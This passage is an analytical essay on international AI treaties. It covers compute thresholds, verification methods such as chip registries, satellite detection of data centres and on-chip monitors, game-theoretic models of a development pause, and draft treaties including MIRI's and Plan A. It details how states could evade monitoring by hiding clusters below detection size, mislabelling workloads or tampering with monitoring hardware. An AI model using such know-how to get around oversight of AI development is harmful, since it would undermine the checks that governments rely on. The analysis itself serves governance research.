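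This reply is convincing for some conditions but not others. It's reasonable to forbid a country to use donated computing power to develop weapons, because the gift creates that danger. It's much harder to justify requiring the country to use only the giver's cloud companies, or to stay out of a Chinese-led organisation. The deal should also leave the country better off than if the giver had never restricted the technology, so lifting a new export ban doesn't count as a benefit.

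An agreement can protect recipients without destroying their incentive to comply. Suppose A must give B two years' notice before ending the package, so that B can look for other suppliers. In the earlier example, the future of the package was worth 18 to B, and A had to catch one breach in six. The delay lowers B's loss to 18 × 0.9², or about 14.6, so A has to catch about one breach in five, provided B goes back to complying during the notice period. A would still need the right to immediately cut off anyone using its models for an attack.

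## Verification: connecting a breach to a consequence

In the last example, state A had to catch about one in five of state B's breaches to keep B honest. Catching a breach, in this sense, takes four steps: the rule must make clear what counts as a breach, A needs a means of verification (a way to check whether B keeps its commitments), someone has to decide that A's evidence proves a breach, and the penalty must come while it can still hurt B. If each step works 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four work only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). That is more than enough in the basic example, but too little if unrelated disputes also have a 0.2 chance per round of ending the package, because A then needs to catch 58% of breaches.

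### Rules that someone can check

The White House Accord fails at the first step, because a company could hardly break it. The signatories wrote that "we believe each company should implement" controls and audits, and a company can hold that belief without having any controls. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Homeland Security News Wire), by a former negotiator of security agreements between companies and the US government, notes that the accord uses the firm word "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly.

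A rule is easier to check if it sets a limit on a specific quantity, usually the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU and the United States had both relied on figures reported by companies and had no independent technical way to check them.

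Some rules are easy to check but don't achieve their purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) points out that inspectors could prove that a developer stayed under a training limit without learning whether the limit makes anyone safer. A developer can stay under the limit and still gain capability by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, or by giving a finished model more computing power for each question. Better algorithms also reduce the computation that a dangerous model needs, so the limit has to fall over time. As it falls, more actors have enough equipment to break it, and inspectors have to look for smaller facilities.

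The United States and China would have to agree on claims that each can check about the other. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses checking them through oversight, technical proof and computing infrastructure, and cautions that these methods differ in maturity.

### What inspectors could monitor today

Inspectors have to check how B uses the computers it has declared and look for any it has hidden. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concluded that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project. They could not yet verify rules about the computations inside data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would be hard to verify even then.

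The main methods differ a lot in readiness:

| Method | Stated readiness | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Under a year, according to Scher and Thiergart | It misses chips that owners don't declare |
| Data-centre inspection | Possible now, according to Ansari | Inspectors can count chips without knowing what they compute |
| Records of computing use | Cloud companies already keep many of them | A company can mislabel its work |
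| Chips that report their location | Two to four years, according to Scher and Thiergart | A thief can copy a chip's secret key |
| Monitoring devices added to existing chips | One to two years to develop and one to install, according to Scher and Thiergart | The maker can build in a hidden weakness |
| Counters built into new chips | 18 months to four years to develop and four more to spread, in an estimate that Ansari cites | The owner can tamper with them |
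| Whistleblower programmes | Ready now, according to Baker and colleagues | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |

Scher and Thiergart made their estimates in 2024, and the development times they gave only start counting once someone begins the work. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), December 2026), a non-specialist's survey of the field, still found the technical tools unready. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Inspectors can easily see that a data centre is off, but a shutdown would also stop permitted work. Better tools would make an agreement cheaper because data centres could keep running.

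A method of monitoring computing use that works between partners can fail between rivals. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95% accuracy in a cooperative setting. Nobody has systematically tested it on a company that is disguising its work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every task their chips perform. They argue that basic logs wouldn't withstand the pressure to cheat during a slowdown, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. An error of that size could hide the work of 60,000 chips at a company that has a million.

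Hidden data centres are the harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably find facilities with at least 10,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, which draw about 10 megawatts. These facilities are recognisable by their cooling equipment, whereas a site with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and none of the smaller ones. If a state hides its chips, even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them might escape notice.

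Records of who owns AI chips help limit how many a state could hide. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. New chips are much easier to trace because few factories make them.

Inspectors also need to know that the monitoring hardware is genuine. In *Part III* of their series on hardware that can report or restrict what an AI chip does, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest thoroughly testing a random one in every 1,000 finished devices. If a state slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance of testing at least one of them would be 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). With only 100, it would be about 10%.

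Governments could practise verification before they have an AI treaty by checking exported chips, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes. An exporter would check where its chips are, who has them and how they are used. These checks would only detect violations, and someone would still have to respond to those violations.

### From an alarm to a decision

Suppose B has a 10% chance of cheating in any given year. A's monitoring raises an alarm in 80% of the years when B cheats and 5% of the years when it doesn't. A will then get a correct alarm in 8% of all years and a false one in 4.5%, so more than a third of its alarms will be false.

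If the treaty requires a second, independent method of the same accuracy to confirm each alarm, only about 3% of confirmed alarms will be false. But A will then confirm only 64% of breaches, and the second check takes time. Baker and colleagues recommend several largely independent layers of monitoring. The parties would have to decide in advance how many layers must indicate a breach before anyone acts.

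An agreement also has to say who judges the evidence. The White House Accord does not, and according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it names no federal agency to supervise the companies. The research on monitoring has a similar gap. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, do not specify what should trigger a response or how states would settle disputes.

If B has a veto over the finding, the judging body will never find against it, but if A decides alone, it can use a doubtful alarm to win a concession on something else. Baker and colleagues suggest making the decision easier by treating a refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a breach in itself. Judges then only have to establish that B refused, even if they never learn what the inspectors would have found.

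Chips that stop working unless several governments regularly renew permission would make the response to a breach automatic. But Aarne and Petrie warn that if three states or blocs issue the permissions by majority vote, any two of them can threaten to let the permissions for the third's chips expire. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out in detail how to share control over the permissions safely.

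A treaty could instead match the response to the strength of the evidence. It might suspend new benefits for 60 days after a first alarm and end the package only after a formal finding. Remote access to computing power suits this approach because A can restore it as quickly as cut it off.

### Gan's model of the response window

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how quickly a country must respond to a breach. Two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, agree to pause frontier AI development for 36 months while continuing safety research. Either could secretly resume development. If the other finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and the race resumes.

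If the leader stops and the follower doesn't, the follower needs 12 months to draw level, twice its original lag. At first, 81% of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. In a simplified version with constant research speed, the catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

where G is the capability gap, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that copied ideas close each month.

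Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. The follower's catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after a year of pause and 5.74 months after two, although the visible gap between the two countries' models stays the same. The response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart after a finding.

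The payoffs in Gan's main example are the same for both countries:

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 each, before paying for monitoring |
| Both race | 1.0 each |
| One advances and the other doesn't respond | 3.2 for the one that advances, 0.6 for the other |
| One advances and the other responds in time | 1.0 each |

The payoffs come from assumed values for survival, strategic control and development costs. The assumed risk of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. For example, a mutual pause gives each country 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, where 3 is the value of surviving with half the control and 0.2 is the cost of pausing.

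The countries choose a monitoring intensity m, the average number of times per month that monitoring would expose a cheat. The chance of exposing one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Compliance pays if

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

which simplifies to m ≥ 0.383/w. A shorter window therefore needs more monitoring. Each country pays 27m for it, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from pausing together instead of racing. Cooperation can hold only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains. The simpler compliance formula used earlier took the chance of detection as given, whereas here the countries have to buy it.

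| Month of the pause | Follower's window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Can cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The cost of monitoring reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than pay for it.

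In this example, a 32% chance of exposure within the window is enough to deter cheating at the start of the pause, so a country that did cheat would still succeed 68% of the time. A government worried about catastrophe might not accept those odds. Cutting the chance of success to 10% would take monitoring that costs about 5.2, more than three times what either country gains.

Gan varied the assumptions and got these dates:

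| Version | Catch-up time needed (months) | Cooperation can hold until |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.89 | Month 18.9 |
| The response takes one month | 7.89 | Month 14.8 |
| The response takes two months | 8.89 | Month 10.9 |
| Verified, matched safety research | 5.44 | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 3.45 | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring at double the cost | 13.79 | Never |

Each month between a finding and the restart shortens the agreement by about four months. A panel that takes eight weeks to weigh the evidence would therefore shorten it by roughly seven months, which is another reason to allow provisional penalties. The model doesn't apply after the date of 31.8, because the pause would then end before a secret programme could catch up.

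These dates come from an illustrative calibration and aren't forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are another group's scenario targets. The model has no false alarms, and its cost of monitoring covers resources but not the secrets that inspectors might learn. It also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, even though a leader that waited out the whole pause would still reach the most advanced AI first, at month 39.6.

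The results depend especially on how dangerous a race is. In the scenario behind the model, racing from the start carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, twice the risk in the game. With the scenario's risks, the leader would at first rather let the follower advance than restart the race, so its threat to respond isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation can hold only from then until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 28% risk, the countries gain so little from pausing that cooperation ends almost immediately.

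The general mechanism seems sounder than the dates. If computing power grows during a pause, a cheat needs less time, and monitoring that was enough at the start eventually won't be.

Giving the follower chips in return for restraint could shorten the time the leader has to respond to a breach. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as much computing power as the leader. At the baseline monitoring cost, the two could then never sustain a pause.

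Other economic benefits could prolong cooperation. Suppose a follower caught cheating also lost trade worth 0.5, reducing its payoff after exposure from 1.0 to 0.5. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, the necessary window would fall from 6.89 to 5.4 months, and cooperation could hold until about month 25. That is about as much extra time as matched safety research provides.

### Why safety research and cheap monitoring reinforce each other

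Matched safety research means the follower does as much safety work as the leader while both comply. In Gan's simulations, this lowers the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the game reduces the risk under cooperation from 10% to 6.8% and raises each country's payoff from 2.5 to about 2.6.

The higher payoff has two effects. Cheating is less tempting, so the countries need less monitoring, and each is willing to pay more for it because there is more to protect. The shortest window in which cooperation can hold is

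w = cost per unit of monitoring × temptation to cheat ÷ gain from cooperation

where the temptation is the 0.383 in the main example. Cheap monitoring lowers the first term, while safety research lowers the second and raises the gain. Their effects multiply. Halving the monitoring cost reduces the necessary window from 6.89 to 3.45 months, and adding matched safety research reduces it to about 2.7.

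Safety research can make cooperation possible even when monitoring would otherwise be too expensive. If monitoring costs twice the baseline, the countries need a window of 13.79 months, and the window is never that long. With matched safety research they need about 10.9 months, so cooperation could start and hold for roughly the first four months. That might be long enough to develop cheaper monitoring methods.

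Cheap monitoring in turn makes it affordable for each country to confirm that the other is doing the extra safety research, which counts only if it can be confirmed. Some of the same inspections could cover both promises, since a record of how a data centre used its chips would show safety work as well as any forbidden training. Gan calculates that matched safety research still extends the agreement as long as verifying it raises the unit cost of monitoring by less than 27%.

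### What a lagging state can offer the leader

In Gan's main example the leader gains as much from a pause as the follower. A real leader may think it can win the race and see little reason to stop. Aarne and Petrie analyse this with a simpler game in which cooperation is worth 1 to each state, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. A state prefers cooperation if

W × (1 − D) × P < 1

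where W is the value of winning the race safely, D is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and P is the state's chance of winning if it breaks the agreement first. With W = 1.5 and D = 0.1, cooperation is stable as long as P is below 74%. Fast detection keeps P close to 50%, because the other side can respond before the cheat builds up a lead.

The same test applies to the decision to join. A leader with an 80% chance of winning would expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from the race, so it would stay out. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the lagging state could offer concessions until the agreement is worth more to the leader than the race. In this example, the concessions would have to be worth slightly more than 0.08 to the leader. The laggard expects just 0.27 from a race, so it could give up nearly three quarters of the agreement's value to it and still prefer to join.

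But a concession that persuades the leader to join also gives the follower less reason to comply. If the follower gave up a fifth of its value, it would cheat whenever its chance of winning by moving first exceeded 59%, down from 74%. The effect is stronger with Gan's numbers. If the follower's payoff from a mutual pause fell from 2.5 to 2.3, the necessary window would rise from 6.89 to 10.9 months, and cooperation could hold only until around month 4.

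The type of monitoring hardware also affects what happens after a breach. Aarne and Petrie distinguish chips that only report violations from chips that block them. Blocking is safer while it works, but if one state finds a way around it, the other state's chips remain restricted, so the cheating state gains a bigger lead. Chips that only report violations let the compliant state respond at once, but the race that follows is more sudden because both states have large amounts of unrestricted computing power ready to use.

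The follower's best concession may be to give inspectors better access. Suppose it opened its data centres more fully, losing 0.2 through exposed secrets, and this halved the burden of monitoring. The necessary window would be about 5.5 months, and cooperation could hold until about month 25. At the start of the pause, the leader's monitoring burden would be about 0.6 instead of 0.86.

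## Draft treaties that combine all three

Governments have not yet signed an AI agreement in which safety rules, chip controls and economic benefits depend on one another, but researchers have drafted some. A draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban training runs above a fixed size. The conditional AI safety treaty would stop a model only if testers found it too dangerous. Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, would let development continue slowly under joint American and Chinese regulation.

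### The MIRI draft

MIRI, a US research group, expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Its governance team published a treaty in fifteen articles in November 2025, in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Members would promise not to develop artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce such a system, so the draft limits the number of computing operations in training:

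- Below 10²² operations, anyone can train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must show monitors its code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal.
- Further training of a finished model, including any that predates the treaty, is illegal above 10²³.

The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ by 2025. Companies could keep running all of these models, so the public wouldn't lose the AI it already has. Narrow systems for uses such as medicine or driving could get permission to exceed the limit.

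Members would have 120 days to bring every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into a declared facility and give the monitors a register of the chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. A cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10²² operations but two years to perform 10²⁴, so the owner of an unregistered one could train a small model but couldn't practically train a banned one. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. If monitors couldn't verify what some chips were doing, the operator would have to turn them off.

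The draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Members couldn't fund, teach or publish prohibited research, and each would need a secure system for containing prohibited discoveries made by accident.

Developers' secrets would get some protection, since inspectors couldn't take data or storage devices from a training site. But the monitoring body would have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A French or South Korean company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would therefore have to reveal its methods to the two leading AI powers.

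This monitoring body, the Coalition Technical Body, would track chips, review training runs and update the thresholds. It would answer to an Executive Council, which at first would include only the United States and China, each with a veto. In an emergency, the body's director could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Other coalition members could suggest amendments but not vote on them.

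Chips are also the main economic incentive. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another but not sell them to outsiders, and only members could operate large clusters. Scher and colleagues describe the ability to make and own chips without a hostile response as an incentive to join. This rewards countries that have no chips, but it threatens countries that already have them with a hostile response if they stay out. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender its clusters and chipmaking machines or disable them under supervision.

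Members would normally start with trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans against violators and non-members that pursue superintelligence. If these measures failed, any member could use cyberattacks or military strikes to disable the AI hardware. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and it couldn't occupy territory permanently.

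### The conditional AI safety treaty

After reviewing earlier draft treaties, Scholefield and colleagues proposed one that would let AI safety institutes set and revise the threshold instead of fixing a number. The institutes would test each model above the threshold at intervals during development, with access to its internal workings. Accredited private auditors would check how the developer protects its systems and manages risk. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power they use. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models, and it would need both the United States and China.

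The institutes "should be convinced" that a model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk, whether from misuse, loss of human control or another malfunction, and governments must pause its development if the institutes determine that it does. An inconclusive test would stop the model under the first standard but not under the second. Such results may be common. Britain's institute has said that tests can't currently certify a model as safe, and a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help anyone build a weapon. Negotiators would have to choose one standard, and their choice would probably determine how often the treaty stopped development.

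The institutes could also ask developers to prove that the risk is below a set numerical limit. The US nuclear regulator, for example, aims for less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. AI developers don't yet have comparable methods for calculating a model's risk.

Because of secrecy, each institute might have to test its own country's models and accept the other institutes' findings about theirs. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

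Scholefield and colleagues discuss joint research, shared benefits and trade as incentives for joining. They consider the last two the most promising, but their list of treaty provisions includes none of the three. A developer's permission to continue depends on its audits, but states receive nothing in return for complying. The draft therefore combines technical and security commitments and leaves economic ones for later.

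### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published Plan A in July 2026 as a scenario called *AI 2040*. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal, in which the two countries regulate frontier AI together so that neither has to fear the other will cut corners and race ahead.

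Companies in several countries would keep building more capable models, but slowly. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's six authors, told Axios for *First look* (2026) that development should take many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of a single year. The plan restricts improvements to algorithms but lets computing power keep growing, whereas the MIRI draft restricts both.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. It includes licensed "whitesites", auditors from the rival country, and a system that tracks 98.5% of chips. Each government would regulate its own companies, as Kokotajlo explains in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). But each would also hold kill switches that could permanently shut off the other's chips. Some data centres would be in third countries,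 which could seize them if their owners left the agreement. Scher and colleagues list kill switches and data centres in third countries as possible additions to their own treaty.

The economic reward is continued growth. Kokotajlo argues that GDP could double every year even during the slowdown, and he wants AI to spread widely through the economy. That forecast is very speculative, but if it is even partly right, both countries would have a lot to lose by breaking the deal.

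### The drafts side by side

| | MIRI draft | Conditional AI safety treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical rule | No training above 10²⁴ operations; approval required above 10²² | Audits above a threshold that safety institutes set; a pause if the risk is unacceptable | Slow development, with limits on better algorithms |
| Security measure | Monitored sites for clusters above 16 H100s; a ban on sharing prohibited research | Security audits of developers; identity checks on cloud customers | Chip tracking, licensed sites, rival auditors and kill switches |
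| Economic reward or penalty | Members keep access to chips; outsiders and violators face sanctions | Trade and shared benefits suggested but not in the provisions | Continued growth; a rival can shut off computing power |
| Decision-maker | The United States and China by consensus, advised by a technical body | Safety institutes decide and governments carry it out | The United States and China jointly, each regulating its own firms |
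| What depends on what | Access to chips depends on membership and monitoring | Permission to develop a model depends on its audits | Each country's restraint depends on the other's |

The commitments in the MIRI draft depend on each other more than those in the other two drafts. Nobody could check the training limit without the chip register, and the limit would soon be too high if research weren't banned.

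### An undeclared data centre

Suppose state B hides 1,000 H100s in a warehouse, too few for satellites to find reliably, and starts training a model. A technician tells state A.

Under the MIRI draft, B has broken the treaty by leaving the chips off the register, whatever it does with them. If A raises the matter through the dispute procedure, B has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. A can then request a challenge inspection. Once the Executive Council approves the request, B must open the site within 24 hours, and officials can search anyone who leaves in the meantime.

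If the Council decides immediately, all this takes about six days. A thousand H100s need about 12 days to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations, so if the tip came on the first day, inspectors would arrive when B was halfway there. A could save time by requesting the inspection at once. With 10,000 chips, B would reach the limit in 28 hours, before it had to acknowledge A's message.

If B is an ordinary member, the United States and China can agree to inspect the site, take B's chips and call for sanctions. But if B is one of those two, it can veto the inspection and any finding against it, because the Council acts only by consensus. A would then have to decide alone whether its evidence justified sanctions or an attack. The Council would review an attack afterwards, but A has a veto there too. The formal procedure therefore works best against ordinary members, which matter less than the United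 States and China. To restrain those two, the treaty relies on each fearing what the other might do.

Under the conditional treaty, B may have broken a duty to report its chip purchases, and A could seek an inspection, although the draft sets no deadline for inspections. The training run would breach the treaty only if it exceeded the institutes' threshold without the required audits. If the institutes then found an unacceptable risk, B's government would have to pause the project. This could work well if a company had hidden the data centre from the government. If the government had hidden it, enforcement would depend on the violator, and the treaty lists no penalty for refusing to pause. Linking compliance to trade or shared computing power would fill this gap.

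Plan A tolerates a small amount of cheating. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that countries could declare about 99% of their computing power and that covert projects would fall behind the declared ones. If 1.5% of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count escaped tracking, about 300,000 would be missing, and the tracked chips would outnumber them 66 to one. B's 1,000 chips would matter even less, and their share would shrink as the declared data centres grew.

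If A found the warehouse anyway, it could use its kill switches on B's declared data centres. B would therefore be risking nearly all its computing power to gain a tiny amount more. But B could do the same to A, so A might not want to use such a drastic penalty over 1,000 chips. The threat of a smaller penalty, such as temporarily shutting down one site, would be more believable.

### The cost of slowing down

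Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up some benefits of better AI, hurt industry and financial markets, end the American lead and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. It could also help authoritarian governments by centralising AI infrastructure and tracking researchers, although they think an uncontrolled race would concentrate power even more.

Their main reply is that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, since societies take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

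This is a strong argument for anyone who accepts the 10% estimate and thinks a halt would greatly reduce it. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% might reasonably refuse to halt progress for decades. The conditional treaty might suit them better, because its largest burden arises only when a model fails. Plan A tries to lower the risk while keeping the growth. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, arguing that people can enjoy AI's benefits only if they avoid its dangers.

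### Thresholds that age

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train when the treaty starts would take only 10²² a little over four years later, and anyone could train it without permission. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed about sevenfold by itself.

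The MIRI draft lets the technical body lower its thresholds, but Scher and colleagues think that wouldn't be enough, because ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They therefore want to restrict research, which they concede is normally a bad idea. The research restrictions may be the hardest part of the treaty to enforce. They estimate that the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, whom governments could plausibly track, but a new approach to AI might need just a few people and common hardware.

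A limit on training also leaves existing models free to run, including models like the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that the models that existed then didn't obviously seem capable of doing much to advance superintelligence. They warned that if governments waited, an agreement would need more invasive controls on how people use models.

A critic of Plan A made a related complaint in the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, arguing that the plan should forbid researchers to share their discoveries because somebody might publish a method that produces superintelligence on modest hardware. An author of the plan replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. Another participant pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such a method, each could secretly use it.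 Publishing it would be even worse, because then everyone could use it. Neither openness nor secrecy solves the problem once someone has found the method, so both treaties depend on slowing the search for it. The project also describes a stricter option, Plan S, which the author said "might even be better than Plan A".

### The risk of war

The military clause in the MIRI draft could start the kind of conflict a treaty should prevent. Scher and colleagues reply that states will protect themselves whether or not a treaty allows it, as Israel and the United States did when they bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They argue that written rules make the threat clearer, and therefore a better deterrent, and also harder to abuse.

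This reply is more convincing for members than for outsiders. Members would agree not to retaliate against a justified strike, but a non-member would have made no such promise and might have nuclear weapons. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits aims at superintelligence. That presumption would cover an unauthorised run a third the size of DeepSeek-V3's. The attacker would still have to show that force was necessary and proportionate, but one of the two Council members could block any ruling against itself. Removing the presumption, or reserving force for much larger runs, would make the clause less dangerous.

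### Would the leading powers join?

Scher and colleagues acknowledged that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. President Trump has since rejected any international scheme to govern AI. But Scher and colleagues argue that everybody loses a race to superintelligence, so leaders who understood this would want to stop. Such states should also need little enforcement. If B believes that cheating would probably destroy it too, its gain from cheating (g in the earlier formula) is negative, and B complies even without monitoring.

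The logic is sound, but it requires B to fear its own project as well as A's. A government that trusts its engineers to build superintelligence safely would still see a benefit in cheating. A participant in the Plan A discussion similarly argued that a government needs to be much less worried to sign a deal than to hold back when it could cheat in secret. Every later government would also have to share that fear, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues don't rely on that fear, since they included the military clause partly to deter anyone who wrongly thinks reckless development would benefit them.

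The AI Futures Project is also cautious about Plan A's chances. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the project's individual estimates of the plan happening range from 3% to 15%. The project also estimates about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs.

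A 48% chance of collapse over ten years is about 6% a year. In the earlier example, that would raise the share of breaches A must catch from 17% to about 28%, which is a much smaller problem than getting the two countries to sign.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that states would be reluctant to sign Plan A because it leaves a lot to be settled by brute force, whereas agreements normally narrow what the parties can fight over. For example, a country could threaten to use kill switches in a dispute over trade or Taiwan.

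MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt its whole treaty at once. In its summary, it suggests that the United States and China first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and start tracking chips at home. They would then set up secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs, before negotiating limits and jointly testing ways to verify them. Most of these steps would be useful even if the later ones never happened. Scher and colleagues also expect that governments would put different parts of the draft into different agreements, as they did with nuclear inspections, non-proliferation and arms reductions.

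## Separate agreements and parallel talks

Governments already spread their AI commitments across separate agreements, often in different organisations, without an overall plan. A European treaty deals mainly with human rights, UN bodies offer scientific advice and a place to talk, Pax Silica deals with supply chains, and the United States and China discuss AI incidents with each other.

### Different bodies for different commitments

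The Council of Europe's AI convention is binding and mostly about rights, but some of its articles are also technical commitments. According to the R Street Institute, an American think tank, Article 16 asks parties to assess the risks and impacts of AI systems throughout their life, and Article 13 asks for controlled environments where developers can test systems under official supervision. The institute illustrates why transparency matters with the example of an AI fraud detector that blocks a bank customer's payment. The convention has no rules written specifically for a frontier model that escapes from a test.

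The convention exempts national defence, so a state could comply fully while building autonomous weapons. The exemption probably made the convention easier to sign. The first ten signatories, in September 2024, included the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel, all of which have military uses for AI. But the United States can't ratify the convention without the Senate's consent. Even after ratification, much of the convention's effect would depend on national law. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, for instance, so the article on personal data might protect Americans less than Europeans.

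The UN has so far mainly contributed evidence. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions and presented its first report at the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that the panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. A neutral panel could help with the problem that Haas described, since states that agree on the facts may need less persuading to accept a safety standard. However, the panel's mandate lasts only three years, and the Dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

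While preparing for the Dialogue, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. If those answers are representative, a global safety agreement would probably need an economic part to attract most governments.

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies that includes the United States, could in principle combine technical, security and economic commitments. Its leaders met in Évian, France, in June 2026 and had lunch with executives from several AI companies. The talks on AI covered supply chain security, incident sharing and infrastructure, but the specific AI commitments that Tanner and colleagues describe are about protecting children, for example by making chatbots suitable for a user's age. A month earlier, the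 G7 had updated the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, through which companies describe how they manage AI risks, but the leaders' texts didn't mention it.

A global AI regulator looks unlikely for now. At the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for common testing standards, better verification, international incident reports and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. France wanted an international framework, and China's ambassador called for stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, opposed a global regulatory body. He wanted governments to develop their own expertise and share best practices. The United States has a veto, so the Council can't create a regulator without American consent.

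Still, the United States was willing to make some AI agreements. Xi Jinping was in Washington that same week, and he and President Trump agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

### Who signed what

The memberships of the main texts overlap only partly:

| | Council of Europe convention | Paris Declaration | San Francisco Declaration | World AI Cooperation Organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
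| United States | Signed | No | Signed | No |
| China | No | No | No | Signed |
| United Kingdom | Signed | On the Dutch list but not the Canadian one | Signed | No |
| Japan | Signed | On the Dutch list but not the Canadian one | Signed | No |
| Canada | Signed | Signed | No | No |
| Norway | Signed | Signed | No | No |
| Israel | Signed | No | Signed | No |
| India | No | No | Signed | No |

None of the four includes both the United States and China, which together hold most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. The United States signed the San Francisco text on supply chains but not the Paris text on testing. If the Dutch list is right, Japan and the United Kingdom signed both.

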